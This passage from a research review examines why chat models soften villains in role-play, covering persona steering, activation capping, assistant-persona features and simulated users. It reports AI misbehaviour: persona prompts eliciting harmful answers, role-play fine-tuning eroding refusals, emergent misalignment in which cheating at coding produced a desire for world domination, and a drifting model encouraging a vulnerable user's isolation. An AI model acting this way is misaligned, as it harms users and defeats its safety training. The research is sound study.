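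With steering, all three models took on the roles more fully. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma tended to adopt a nonhuman identity, and Llama did both about equally often. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose, such as Gemma's line as a judge, "I am the gavel." None of the 50 roles was a villain, and the questions concerned identity, so the test doesn't show whether steering would make a character more cunning. A theatrical Agnes might be less faithful than a softened one, since Edmund has to mistake her for an ordinary sister-in-law.

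The same researchers came closer to testing softening when they steered villainous personas towards the assistant. They used 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89 percent of the pairs, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions without the persona. Steering reduced harmful answers substantially, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still answered, but harmlessly. For example, Llama in the role of a violent eco-extremist recommended vandalism and cyberattacks before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators afterwards.

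Steering softened the villain by changing the model's activations, without a new prompt or a filter. Moving a persona's activations towards the assistant can therefore make the persona milder while leaving it willing to talk. But the high rate of harmful answers before steering suggests that, in these models, the assistant persona often has too little influence on ordinary role-play to soften villains without steering.

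The experiment also can't separate entanglement from content rules. Answering its questions meant giving real advice on causing harm, which safety training teaches the assistant to withhold. The axis may therefore include both the assistant's temperament and a learned habit of avoiding forbidden content. A better test of temperament would steer the model while it voices a villain whose lines break no rule.

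A related method keeps a model close to its assistant persona throughout a conversation. Lu and colleagues call it activation capping. At selected layers, it changes the activations h to

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant, and τ is a minimum. If v has length 1, τ is 2 and the measured value is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 times v and brings the value up to 2. If the value is already 3, nothing changes.

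Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, Qwen still accepted the role of a broker who arranges insider trading, but it either steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. None of the four tests measured how well the model plays a character, so a developer who adopted capping could soften every villain the model plays without lowering those scores.

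### Looking for the assistant inside a character

The Assistant Axis combines everything that distinguishes the default assistant from the average role. To find out which parts of the assistant remain in a character, Danilov and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction and each a is a strength that can't be negative. There may be tens of thousands of directions, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. A direction together with its strength is called a feature, and a feature *fires* when its strength is above zero. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as dogs or formal speech.

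The main experiment examined layers 9, 17 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B (2025), a small chat model with 34 layers. The researchers wrote 100 everyday messages and rewrote each to express 25 emotions, with the user directing each emotion at the model, at themselves or at someone else. The default assistant received all 7,500 of these messages. The model also answered versions of them in four roles: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. In a third setting, it received 5,000 requests for stories in which a character expresses an emotion. Each reply was 50 tokens long.

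About 69,000 features fired at the words "I" and "you" or at the markers between the user's message and the reply. Danilov and colleagues kept those that fired regularly, differed between settings and, where they could test this, survived rewording of the prompt. They then steered with each remaining feature, had Qwen-3.7 Max (2026) describe any consistent change in the text, and kept only the features with a stable effect. The 529 that passed included 15 that made the model's output more like the assistant's. None of the 150 random directions tried for comparison had this effect.

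Six of the 15 produce the assistant's habits of behaviour. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each one fired.

| What the feature makes the model do | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and validate the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Mention responding to a request | 96.4 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 98.1 | 45.9 | 1.8 |
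| Say it is there to help and chat | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Ask whether there are questions | 85.1 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Mention processing or having a task | 71.2 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Ask whether it can help | 52.9 | 66.8 | 49.7 | 24.2 | 5.7 | not compared |

On average, these features fired in 81.8 percent of assistant samples and 56.6 percent of role-play samples. Features for the assistant's identity as an AI also carried over. One that represents Gemma as a Google language model fired in 11 to 68 percent of samples, depending on the role. In the stories, the behaviour and identity features that the researchers could compare fired in at most 2.2 percent of samples, except one in layer 9, which fired in 21.1 percent.

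Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played characters keep a core of the assistant and add their own traits to it, while narrated characters lack this core. The characters also became more distinct in the later layers, as features for their manner of speech and subject matter appeared. Each speaker had between 53 and 58 percent of the selected features in layer 9 and between 26 and 35 percent in layer 22, so the speakers had less in common by the later layer.

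The finding also held in Llama-3.1-8B (2024), a model from another developer, with independently trained autoencoders. Nine features for the assistant's behaviour and identity fired in an average of 74.2 percent of assistant samples and 56.4 percent of role-play samples, but in at most 0.1 percent of story samples.

### How much of this is leakage

Some of the features may reflect the characters as much as the assistant. Teachers often ask whether there are any questions, and the feature for this fired more often for Jane than for the assistant. The robot scored highest on the feature for having a task to process, and the janitor, who works in a store, scored highest on the one for offering help. A feature that fires more often for a character than for the assistant, and that suits the character's job, is weak evidence that the assistant persona has carried over into the character.

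The overlap also depended on the role. Averaged over the six rows of the table, it was 74 percent for the robot, 63 for the teacher, 59 for the janitor and only 29 for the dog. All four characters are harmless and have no reason to lie to the user, so a villain's overlap with the assistant could be as high as the robot's or lower than the dog's.

The feature for comforting and validating the user is the best candidate for real leakage, because it fired in at least 99.5 percent of samples for every role, even the factory robot, whose role doesn't call for it. It was weaker in the characters, though. By the study's measure of average strength, it was about half as strong in the janitor, robot and dog as in the assistant, and 85 percent as strong in the teacher. The prompts may also have encouraged it, since the user was angry, afraid or overjoyed, and any considerate person would respond to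 that. The study had no hostile character for comparison, so it can't show whether the feature is specific to the assistant or common to anyone who answers an emotional message kindly.

The same problem affects the comparison with stories. A user who asks for a story about a frightened character isn't frightened, so the model has nobody to comfort. Danilov and colleagues also used different characters in the stories than in the role-play, to avoid inflating the overlap between the two settings.

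Other results are harder to attribute to the prompts. Asking for a story is a request, yet the feature for responding to a request fired in only 1.8 percent of story samples. When the researchers amplified the behaviour features, five of the six changed the assistant and the role-played characters but did not change characters in stories. In Llama, when these features had any effect on a story, the assistant appeared as a separate figure or spoke to the user while writing. So the two models seem to keep a narrated character more separate from the assistant than a role-played one. A firmer conclusion would require testing the same character, preferably a villain, in both settings.

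If the difference holds generally, it limits what entanglement can explain. Li and colleagues found that post-training flattened the stories OLMo wrote, and Rettberg and Wigers found little real conflict in stories by GPT-4o mini. In both studies the model narrated. If narrated characters lack the assistant's core, something else must have flattened those stories, such as sharpening or raters' dislike of conflict.

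### Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov and colleagues also found features that are active when a model speaks as a character rather than describing one, a state they call *Immersive Simulation Mode*. In Gemma, the two clearest indicators were features in layer 9. One fires at the start of an immersed reply. It fired in 7.7 percent of assistant samples, at least 90 percent of samples for each role and all of the requested stories. The other stays active while the character speaks. It fired in 4.3 percent of assistant samples and nearly all samples for the janitor, robot and dog, but only 45 percent of those for the teacher.

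Suppressing the second feature made a character sound like an assistant trying to play that character. In the unsteered version, an elven archivist named Lyra adjusts her spectacles amid a faint scent of old parchment. With the feature suppressed, she begins, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." Amplifying it made the prose more literary and gave the character more depth. Llama had one feature with a similar effect that fired in nearly all of the role-play samples and none of the assistant samples.

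On this evidence, a role-played character combines the immersive state with parts of the assistant, while a narrated character has the immersive state without those parts. Role-play therefore resembles an actor playing a part more than one speaker replacing another. Immersion and leakage can also occur together, so a villain who never mentions being an AI may still have the assistant's traits.

A loss of immersion would weaken a villain's dramatisation more than her malice. Agnes, for example, might introduce herself as a patient and remorseless poisoner and then explain her plan. The low score for Jane, the teacher, is a reason to expect this from Agnes. Of the four roles, Jane was the most similar to the assistant in style, and Agnes is also outwardly warm and patient. But one teacher is little evidence of how a model will play poisoners who resemble her.

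Breaking character may depend on another group of features. Four of the 15 assistant features, all in layer 9, make the model comment on a performance instead of giving it. Three of them could bring the assistant back after a character had already replied, but only when the researchers steered with them while the model was reading part of the user's next message. This fits Ghate and colleagues' finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke character when players stepped outside the story, though Haiku is a different model and nobody has examined its features in that test.

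### What an active trait would do to a villain

A feature can be active without softening anything. Danilov and colleagues identified what each feature does by adding it at twice its peak strength, far above its level in normal use. At normal strength, the feature for comforting the user might change a few words or none. To show that the behaviour features hold a villain back, researchers would have to turn them down and find that the model portrays the villain more faithfully.

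Comforting people is also part of Agnes's method. If the user plays Edmund, her line about the cook validates the user, so the feature that fired for every role could make her more convincing. The assistant's kindness softens her only if it changes what she does, for example by making her warn Edmund about the cup. Candour would weaken her as a villain more directly, but none of the six behaviour features represents it.

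These features could therefore help to explain why a villain shows remorse, but not why one shouts at someone she came to charm, since the features produce warmth and she has lost it. Entanglement could explain her shouting only in combination with another process, such as sharpening.

### When training on characters changes the assistant

If the assistant and its characters share parts of a model, training the characters should also affect the assistant. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B (2024), each on the dialogue of a different character from RoleBench. The original model refused 98.5 percent of harmful requests, while the trained copies refused 74.8 percent on average.

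The average alone is weak evidence of a connection between characters, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also reduce a model's safety. The differences between characters are more informative. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5 percent of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 percent. The copies trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9 and 94.0 percent. A general loss of safety from fine-tuning wouldn't explain why the copies trained as villains refused so much less often.

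This result could mean that Freddy's dialogue changed the assistant's own character, or only that the model answered as Freddy, who has no reason to refuse. Only the first would show that a character's traits spread to the assistant. Even then, the influence would run from character to assistant, as in Tang and colleagues' training experiment, whereas softening a villain would require the assistant's traits to spread to the character. The influence could differ in strength between the two directions, because long post-training may have made the assistant's traits much more persistent than those a model learns from one character's lines.

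The damage also varied between models. With ten characters, the average refusal rate on the same test fell from 98.5 to 76.4 percent for LLaMA-3-8B, from 99.0 to 88.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B (2024), and from 99.4 to 93.1 percent for Gemma-2-9B (2024). Any coupling between character and assistant may therefore depend on how the developer originally trained the assistant.

The remedy in *Beware of Your Po!* could itself soften villains. Zhao and colleagues compare three versions of the original model: one without a system prompt, one with a prompt describing the character, and one whose prompt also encourages unsafe behaviour. For each line of training dialogue y in reply to x, they calculate

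s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π_ref is the model without a prompt. If the second score is higher, they label the line harmful. During training, the model learns from all the lines, but an extra penalty keeps its behaviour on the harmful ones close to that of the original assistant.

This raised LLaMA's refusals to 92.5 percent, and its role-play scores were slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. But the method labelled 41 percent of Gaston's lines harmful, compared with 20 percent of Hawking's, and the researchers noticed that Gaston's labelled lines were more abrasive and exaggerated than his others. The penalty therefore pulls the model back towards the assistant persona in Gaston's most characteristic lines. The role-play score measures overlap in wording with reference answers, so it could stay high even if he became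 less menacing.

Work on persona vectors and emergent misalignment gives another reason to think that traits spread. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations for one trait, such as sycophancy, and Lu and colleagues cite research that used these vectors to detect changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. According to persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also produced a desire for world domination, which Anthropic attributes to cheating having implied a malicious character with other malicious traits. By the same reasoning, training a model to be candid and kind could favour a character who would never poison anyone. However, context can limit the spread. *Anthropic Proposes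 Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) reports that training on harmful code causes malicious behaviour, but the effect disappears when the prompts explicitly ask for such code. If a model can learn to write bad code on request without becoming malicious, it may also be able to learn kindness as the assistant's trait without giving it to Agnes.

### How loosely the persona holds

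Models leave the assistant persona easily, which is a serious objection to the entanglement account. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked the tested models' positions on the Assistant Axis. The models stayed near the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved away when the user discussed emotional problems, asked whether AI is conscious or requested a particular authorial voice. If an unhappy user can move a model away from the persona by accident, a direct instruction to play Agnes should do so easily.

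Danilov and colleagues found similar drift. When users expressed strong emotions to Gemma's default assistant, Immersive Simulation Mode sometimes activated without a request for fiction. In longer test conversations, Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama took about four turns to reach the level typical of role-play. Neither model did this in neutral conversations.

But a model can move away from the assistant persona and keep the assistant's warmth. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, a user tells Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdraws from other people. As the model drifts, it promises to be with the user forever and supports a plan to live off-grid. It no longer shows the assistant's judgment, but it expresses more devotion to the user than before. The distance along the axis therefore doesn't show which of the assistant's traits remain, and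 these could include the ones that make Agnes kind.

The assistant persona can also return in the middle of a role. When Qwen played the insider-trading broker without capping, its activations started far from the assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, but requests for explanations and practical advice brought them back. The model consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but by the end it refused in half of the repeated runs to explain how to get a fake passport, even though the user had never asked the broker to become more honest.

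Across many conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The model's position thus appears to depend more on the latest message than on its previous position.

The description of a villain can also lose its influence on the model. Lu and colleagues cite research in which models stayed in character less well after only a few turns, because they paid less attention to the system prompt that described the character. A model with a weak tie to the assistant persona will therefore still struggle to play Agnes if its tie to her character is even weaker.

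The objection therefore counts more against the idea that the assistant persona is always fully present than against the idea that some of its traits persist and others return when a message prompts them. In the second case, Agnes could deceive Edmund convincingly while he talks about the cook, then become candid when he asks how the medicine works, because that question resembles the requests for explanation that brought back Qwen's assistant persona.

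## Unpleasant characters who break no rule

A customer who answers in one word, a pupil who can't subtract and a patient who ignores advice are unlike a helpful assistant, but no content policy forbids them. If models soften these characters too, a ban on harmful content can't be the whole explanation. The drop in fidelity when models play egoists already suggested this. Simulated customers and patients allow a closer test, because researchers can compare some of them with real people.

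If the assistant's traits carry over, the customer should become helpful, the pupil competent and the patient warm. If training has collapsed the model's output, the same customer should appear every time, whether or not he is pleasant. But most of the simulators in these studies received a goal or a profile and no instruction to be unpleasant, so the studies mainly measure what manners a model gives a character when the description doesn't specify them.

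### Customers who are too polite

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, all with the same automated service agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Only 1.0 percent of its turns were short, compared with 29.0 percent for people. People wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while GPT-4o tended to suggest another approach. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with politeness markers in 39.2 percent of simulated customers' turns and 19.9 percent of people's.

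The human baseline is imperfect because it comes from crowd workers acting out assigned goals. A worker hurrying through a task may be curter than a real customer, which would exaggerate the difference.

Sharpening doesn't easily explain the politeness. Most human turns aren't polite, so sharpening the human distribution should make politeness rarer. At γ = 3, a rate of 15.3 percent would fall to about 0.6 percent. Collapse could still explain the politeness through repetitive wording, as it did with the lighthouse stories, since polite customers share phrases such as "please" and "thank you". But the simpler explanation is that GPT-4o kept an assistant's manners when it wrote the customer's turns.

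Zhou and colleagues also describe the simulators as uniform, but their scores compare average rates, not the variation between conversations. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares whole distributions. An ordinary simulator covered 56 percent of the human distribution, averaged over 19 features of behaviour. Personas generated to resemble real users raised this to 79 percent. They also reduced the rate of politeness from 0.50 to 0.14, close to the human rate of 0.15, and the average turn from 55 words to 11, compared with nine for people. The model could therefore write curt customers when it had better descriptions of them.

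Better descriptions don't always help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings, some features moved closer to the human rates, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares real and simulated customers in 374 conversations between an automated sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. At several points in each conversation, a Claude model read the exchange so far and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). For parents who never bought anything, it rated 25.1 percent of the real messages as resisting but only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service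 cost.

| Average error, in stages | Parents who never bought | Parents who later bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Prompt allowing the parent to lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the simulator, because the difference between the two groups barely changed. But the simulator had only the conversation so far, and whether a parent eventually paid depended partly on things the parent hadn't yet said. Even a perfect simulator would therefore seem too keen compared with parents who later refused and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The second row shows that pattern, so permission seems to have removed most of the avoidable error.

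The keenness in this study looks like a default that fills a gap in the description and that an explicit instruction overrides. Softened villains need a stronger explanation, because Agnes's prompt already says she feels no remorse.

### Whether post-training causes it

Ordinary human rudeness might be hard for a model to write for reasons unrelated to post-training. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested this by comparing seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 24 billion parameters. The human conversations came from five collections, and each model wrote eight continuations of each conversation.

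The base models' writing was much closer to that of real speakers. On a 0-to-1 scale of how much two sets of texts overlap, they scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the three collections from Reddit and chatbot logs, while the tuned versions scored substantially lower. So base models don't seem to have any general difficulty writing like ordinary people, including abrupt ones.

The difference also appeared in a travel-planning task, where each speaker had a list of private preferences. People expressed an average of 0.9 preferences per message and base models 0.9 to 1.2, while the tuned versions expressed 2.8 to 6.6. In one conversation, the other speaker asked, "Hi, how are you doing today?" The person, the base model and the tuned model all said they were fine, but the tuned model went on to ask for places that were careful about COVID and had outdoor seating. Kang and colleagues note that tuned models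 repeat the wording of the list, which makes their preferences easier to count, so the true gap is probably smaller.

A traveller who volunteers everything resembles Maeve, who gives away the location of the key. An assistant's helpfulness could cause both behaviours. But a model trained to follow instructions might also treat a profile as a list of things to mention, which would reveal a schemer's plans without making her kinder. The experiment doesn't rule this out because its prompts differed: the base models continued the text of the conversation, while the tuned versions were instructed to simulate a user.

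The same experiment produced evidence of collapse. In every pair, the tuned model's eight continuations of a conversation were more alike in wording and meaning than the base model's. The tuned models were therefore both more forthcoming and more repetitive, so finding one effect in a model does not rule out the other.

*SimBench* (2025) found a related pattern when models predicted how groups of people would answer questions. Instruction tuning improved the predictions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. A model that concentrates on the most common answer would show this pattern regardless of its attitude to those people.

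Further training doesn't easily remove an assistant's habits. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to write users' messages, starting from both base and instruction-tuned versions. It reports that the models that started from base versions were better at ending a conversation, spreading a request over several messages and matching human style, while the two groups were about equally good at keeping to their role. None of these comparisons involved prompting a base model to play a deliberately rude character, so they show more about ordinary speakers than about disagreeable ones.

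### Characters who know too much

A model playing a weak pupil has to make mistakes it could avoid. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a profile listing what they understood and misunderstood. GPT-4o played the pupils in one mathematics exercise, and GPT-5.3-chat played them in a second mathematics exercise and a science exercise.

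When the pupils departed from their profiles, they usually knew too much. They used knowledge or methods they weren't permitted in 36.5, 66.9 and 55.4 percent of the violations in the three exercises. In another 8 to 12 percent, they noticed or corrected a misconception they were supposed to keep. These figures don't show how often pupils fail, because the researchers selected conversations that contained at least one violation. The researchers also had no comparison with real children, who sometimes begin to understand in the middle of a lesson.

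Xu and colleagues then repeated the teachers' questions that had exposed too much knowledge. On the subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3-chat broke the pupil's profile again in 61.7 percent of attempts when it saw only the question, and in 88.3 percent when it saw the whole earlier conversation. The rate was 70.0 percent when the model rewrote the pupil's earlier lines itself, so part of the increase may have come from earlier lines in which the pupil already sounded too capable.

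A teacher's question is a request for an explanation, and such requests also drew Qwen back towards its assistant persona. But a pupil who knows too much is weak evidence of that persona, because any well-read model has knowledge to suppress. Kang and colleagues say that base models struggle to "unknow" things too, although they give no measurements. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less knowledge, which suggests that keeping a pupil ignorant is partly a matter of skill. They ran each case three times but counted only violations, so their results don't show whether the model played the same pupil each time.

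Teachers also find simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and emotionally flat, according to research cited in *StudentSim* (2026). The attentiveness fits an assistant's habits, but the flatness is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assistant's warmth carries over into every character it plays.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that simulated users can be too argumentative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (2026) wrote the user's next message in 1,777 real chatbot conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users disputed the assistant's reply after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements, while Luna disputed 27.1 percent of each. In smaller samples, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) disputed 43 percent of challenges and 24 percent of endorsements, and only Claude Haiku 4.5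 disputed fewer than real users did.

Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. The table gives the percentage of replies that each disputed.

| | Assistant judged right | Assistant judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19 | 24 |
| Luna, after a challenge | 21 | 49 |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7 | 12 |
| Luna, after an endorsement | 16 | 58 |

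In the bottom row, Luna often argues against the views of the user it is playing. One user believed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user replied by restating the claim. Luna, writing as that user, explained why the claim was wrong, whereas an agreeable character would have accepted the assistant's partial agreement.

Such corrections are consistent with training an assistant to be accurate, and they could damage a villain more than politeness does, because a liar has to let false statements stand. The evidence is exploratory, though, and another OpenAI model judged which positions were correct. Instructions can partly reduce the habit, since telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown lowered the effect of correctness from 41 to 31 percentage points.

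### Patients who cooperate

The evidence on simulated patients is thin and consists of professional impressions rather than measured differences from real patients. *PatientAct* (2026) summarises earlier research describing simulated therapy clients who disclose too readily, accept new interpretations of their problems without resistance, and resolve the main problem within one session. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counsellors asked for more resistance and ambivalence. Experts consulted for *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated client in distress overly agreeable, shallow and too polished.

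*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) used simulated patients that were instructed to resist advice. One trainee said that the patient refused every suggestion "in the nicest way possible" and seemed to be "in a loop". The patient may have been nice because the assistant's tendency to comfort the user persisted despite the instruction. Danilov and colleagues found this tendency active in every role-played character they tested. The loop could be a sign of collapse, although repetition within one conversation isn't the same as producing identical patients in different conversations. The model could also have followed the instruction too literally.

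The trainee added that most real people "just lie". A patient who wants to end an awkward conversation may promise to take the advice and then ignore it. The simulated patient refused openly, which is the same kind of mistake as having Maeve shout at the king.

### Moral answers in persona

If a model carries its own values into a role, they should also appear when it answers moral questions as someone else. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 chat models a standard 30-question survey on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model played 100 personas and, as each one, answered every question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

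For each persona p and question q, let μ_pq be the average answer and σ_pq the standard deviation over repeated answers. Costa and colleagues define *robustness* as

R = 1 / (average of σ_pq over all personas and questions)

and *susceptibility*, S, as the standard deviation of μ_pq across personas, averaged over the questions. A high R means that a persona keeps giving the same answer, and a high S means that different personas give different answers.

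| | Robustness, R | Susceptibility, S |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 11.3 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 12.3 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.009 points, and Grok 4's about 0.30. Model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of R. Size had no systematic effect, as the three GPT-4.1 models illustrate. Developers often train models of several sizes with similar methods, so Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines stability. The inference is plausible, but models in a family may also share pretraining data, and the study tested no base models.

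Susceptibility varied much less, and neither family nor size had a statistically significant effect on it. In the NeurIPS 2025 abstract of the same study, larger models were clearly more susceptible, but in the revised analysis this was only a weak trend.

Stable ratings are closer to what collapse predicts than to evidence of carried-over values. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power, so an answer favoured 60 to 40 appears about 98 percent of the time. R therefore mostly measures whether one rating is clearly more likely than the others, and a persona can be as consistent about cruelty as about kindness.

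Susceptibility is more relevant to leakage. Suppose the assistant's own answer is a, and leakage turns each persona's answer into

(1 − λ)μ_pq + λa

where λ is the strength of the leakage. All the personas move closer together, and S falls by the factor 1 − λ. The Claude models' S was only slightly below the 15-model average of 0.78, which is evidence against especially strong leakage of this kind in Claude. But if leakage made every persona kinder by the same amount, S wouldn't change at all. Without human answers for the same personas, the study can't tell how far apart the answers should have been.

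Personas changed the answers on fairness less than they changed the average answer in all 15 models, and the same was true of harm in 13. An assistant's commitment to fairness and avoiding harm could explain this pattern, but so could agreement among people about these values. It could also arise because most models already rated these values highly without a persona, which left little room for higher ratings.

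Costa and colleagues conjecture that Claude's training gives it a more precise picture of how each persona reasons morally. That would help it play villains, yet Claude models played them poorly in Moral RolePlay. Both could be true if a model can represent a character's values accurately and still fail to act on them in a scene. The questionnaire may also have left out difficult characters, because the researchers dropped any persona for whom a model kept refusing to give a rating.

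*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) found that models generally answered personality questionnaires in line with an assigned character, but results varied greatly by task, and some models stayed biased on agreeableness and neuroticism even when the prompt asked for the opposite. The study suggests that the default assistant role may be responsible, since an effective assistant is agreeable and emotionally stable. Careless and unreliable characters would test whether an assistant's diligence also carries over, but there seems to be no comparable evidence on them.

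## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

A single softened scene fits every explanation, so researchers need to vary one condition at a time and measure how the softening changes. The table lists what each cause should produce if it acted alone. Preference tuning has two columns because it can sharpen the model's distribution or tilt it. Forbidden content triggers a tilt under the rules account, while a clash with the assistant's traits triggers one under the entanglement account.

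| Observation | Rules | Collapse (sharpening) | Raters' dislike of darkness (tilt) | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit permission | Villain gets darker wherever permission lifts a rule | No change | No change | No change, unless the wording moves the model away from the assistant |
| Hazardous content crossed with malice | Softening follows the hazard, even for kind characters | Softening follows rarity | Softening follows malice | Softening follows any clash with the assistant's traits |
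| Heroes as well as villains | Heroes suffer only if they break a rule | Both lose variety | Heroes keep their variety | Heroes suffer only if they are unlike the assistant |
| Role-played against narrated villains | Equally soft | Equally soft, if both formats have similar stock scenes | Equally soft | Role-played villain is softer |
| Many samples from one prompt | Varied scenes that stop short of forbidden material | Near-copies, with an occasional faithful scene | Varied scenes, few of them dark | Varied scenes in which the villain keeps the assistant's manners |
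| Each post-training checkpoint | Fidelity falls when safety examples enter | Fidelity and variety fall together | Fidelity falls at preference tuning, whatever happens to variety | Fidelity falls as the assistant persona forms, probably from supervised fine-tuning onwards |
| Assistant-trait activations during villain lines | No link with softness | No link with softness | No link with softness | Stronger in softer lines, and suppressing them restores the villain |

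Some of these observations distinguish the explanations better than others. Checkpoints are hard to interpret on their own, because a developer may combine safety examples, character training and ordinary preference data in the same training stage. Permission to play a villain can affect the model in several ways at once. Heroes serve mainly as a control for the other tests. The four strongest tests vary the content of the scene, the format, the number of samples at each checkpoint, and the activations. Moral RolePlay could supply the characters.

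### Malice without hazardous content

Malice and dangerous information can appear separately in a character's lines, so researchers could test their effects with four versions of a scene. In the first, Agnes charms Edmund into drinking poison without ever naming it. In the second, she also explains how she prepared it. In the third, a nurse coaxes Edmund into taking his medicine. In the fourth, she instead tells a colleague exactly how much of it would kill him. Researchers could also add Edmund's vain cousin, who talks about himself all evening and harms nobody.

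The versions should differ as little as possible, and a small edit is enough to affect role-play. When Jun and colleagues changed only a character's goal from moral to immoral, Qwen3-235B's average role-play score fell by 12.1 points, more than half the drop from rewriting nearly the whole profile. Judges would score character fidelity and record separately whether the dangerous detail appears. Otherwise they could mark a nurse as badly played only because the model left out the lethal dose.

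If Agnes is just as soft when she never names the poison, and the nurse states the dose without hesitation, the published content rules can't be the main cause. If the model plays Agnes faithfully until she starts explaining how to prepare the poison, that would count against both entanglement and the idea that raters generally dislike malice. If the cousin is as tiresome as his description, that would count against entanglement, which predicts that he will start asking the other guests about themselves. To test sharpening, researchers would choose kind and malicious scenes that are equally predictable under a base model. If malice still lowers fidelity, sharpening alone can't explain the softening.

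There is already a hint that villains don't need dangerous content. Jun and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to check the characters' lines in the experiment that amplified the immoral parts of a profile. It flagged 0.3 percent of the immoral characters' lines from Qwen3-8B under ordinary generation and 0.7 percent after amplification, although fidelity in immoral scenes had more than doubled. Most of the villainy that amplification recovered was therefore harmless by that classifier's standards. A developer's own grader could be stricter, and the experiment didn't directly vary how dangerous the content was.

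The main confound is that a rule against helping with poisoning may have spread to poisoners in general, so that malice alone is enough for the model to soften Agnes. Researchers could check this by adding malicious acts that resemble nothing in a content policy, such as ending a friend's engagement with a lie. The softening should weaken as scenes get further from forbidden requests if it comes from an overextended rule, but not if it comes from a dislike of malice.

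### The same villain in a conversation and in a story

The entanglement account's most distinctive prediction is about format, because Danilov and colleagues found the assistant's features active in role-played characters and nearly absent from narrated ones. To test whether this difference affects villains, researchers would have a model write the same moment twice. One prompt begins "You are Agnes", with the user speaking as Edmund, and the other asks for a story about the two of them. Both contain the same profile and the same few opening exchanges, and the model writes only what Agnes says and does next. Judges see her reply without the surrounding format and don't know which prompt produced it.

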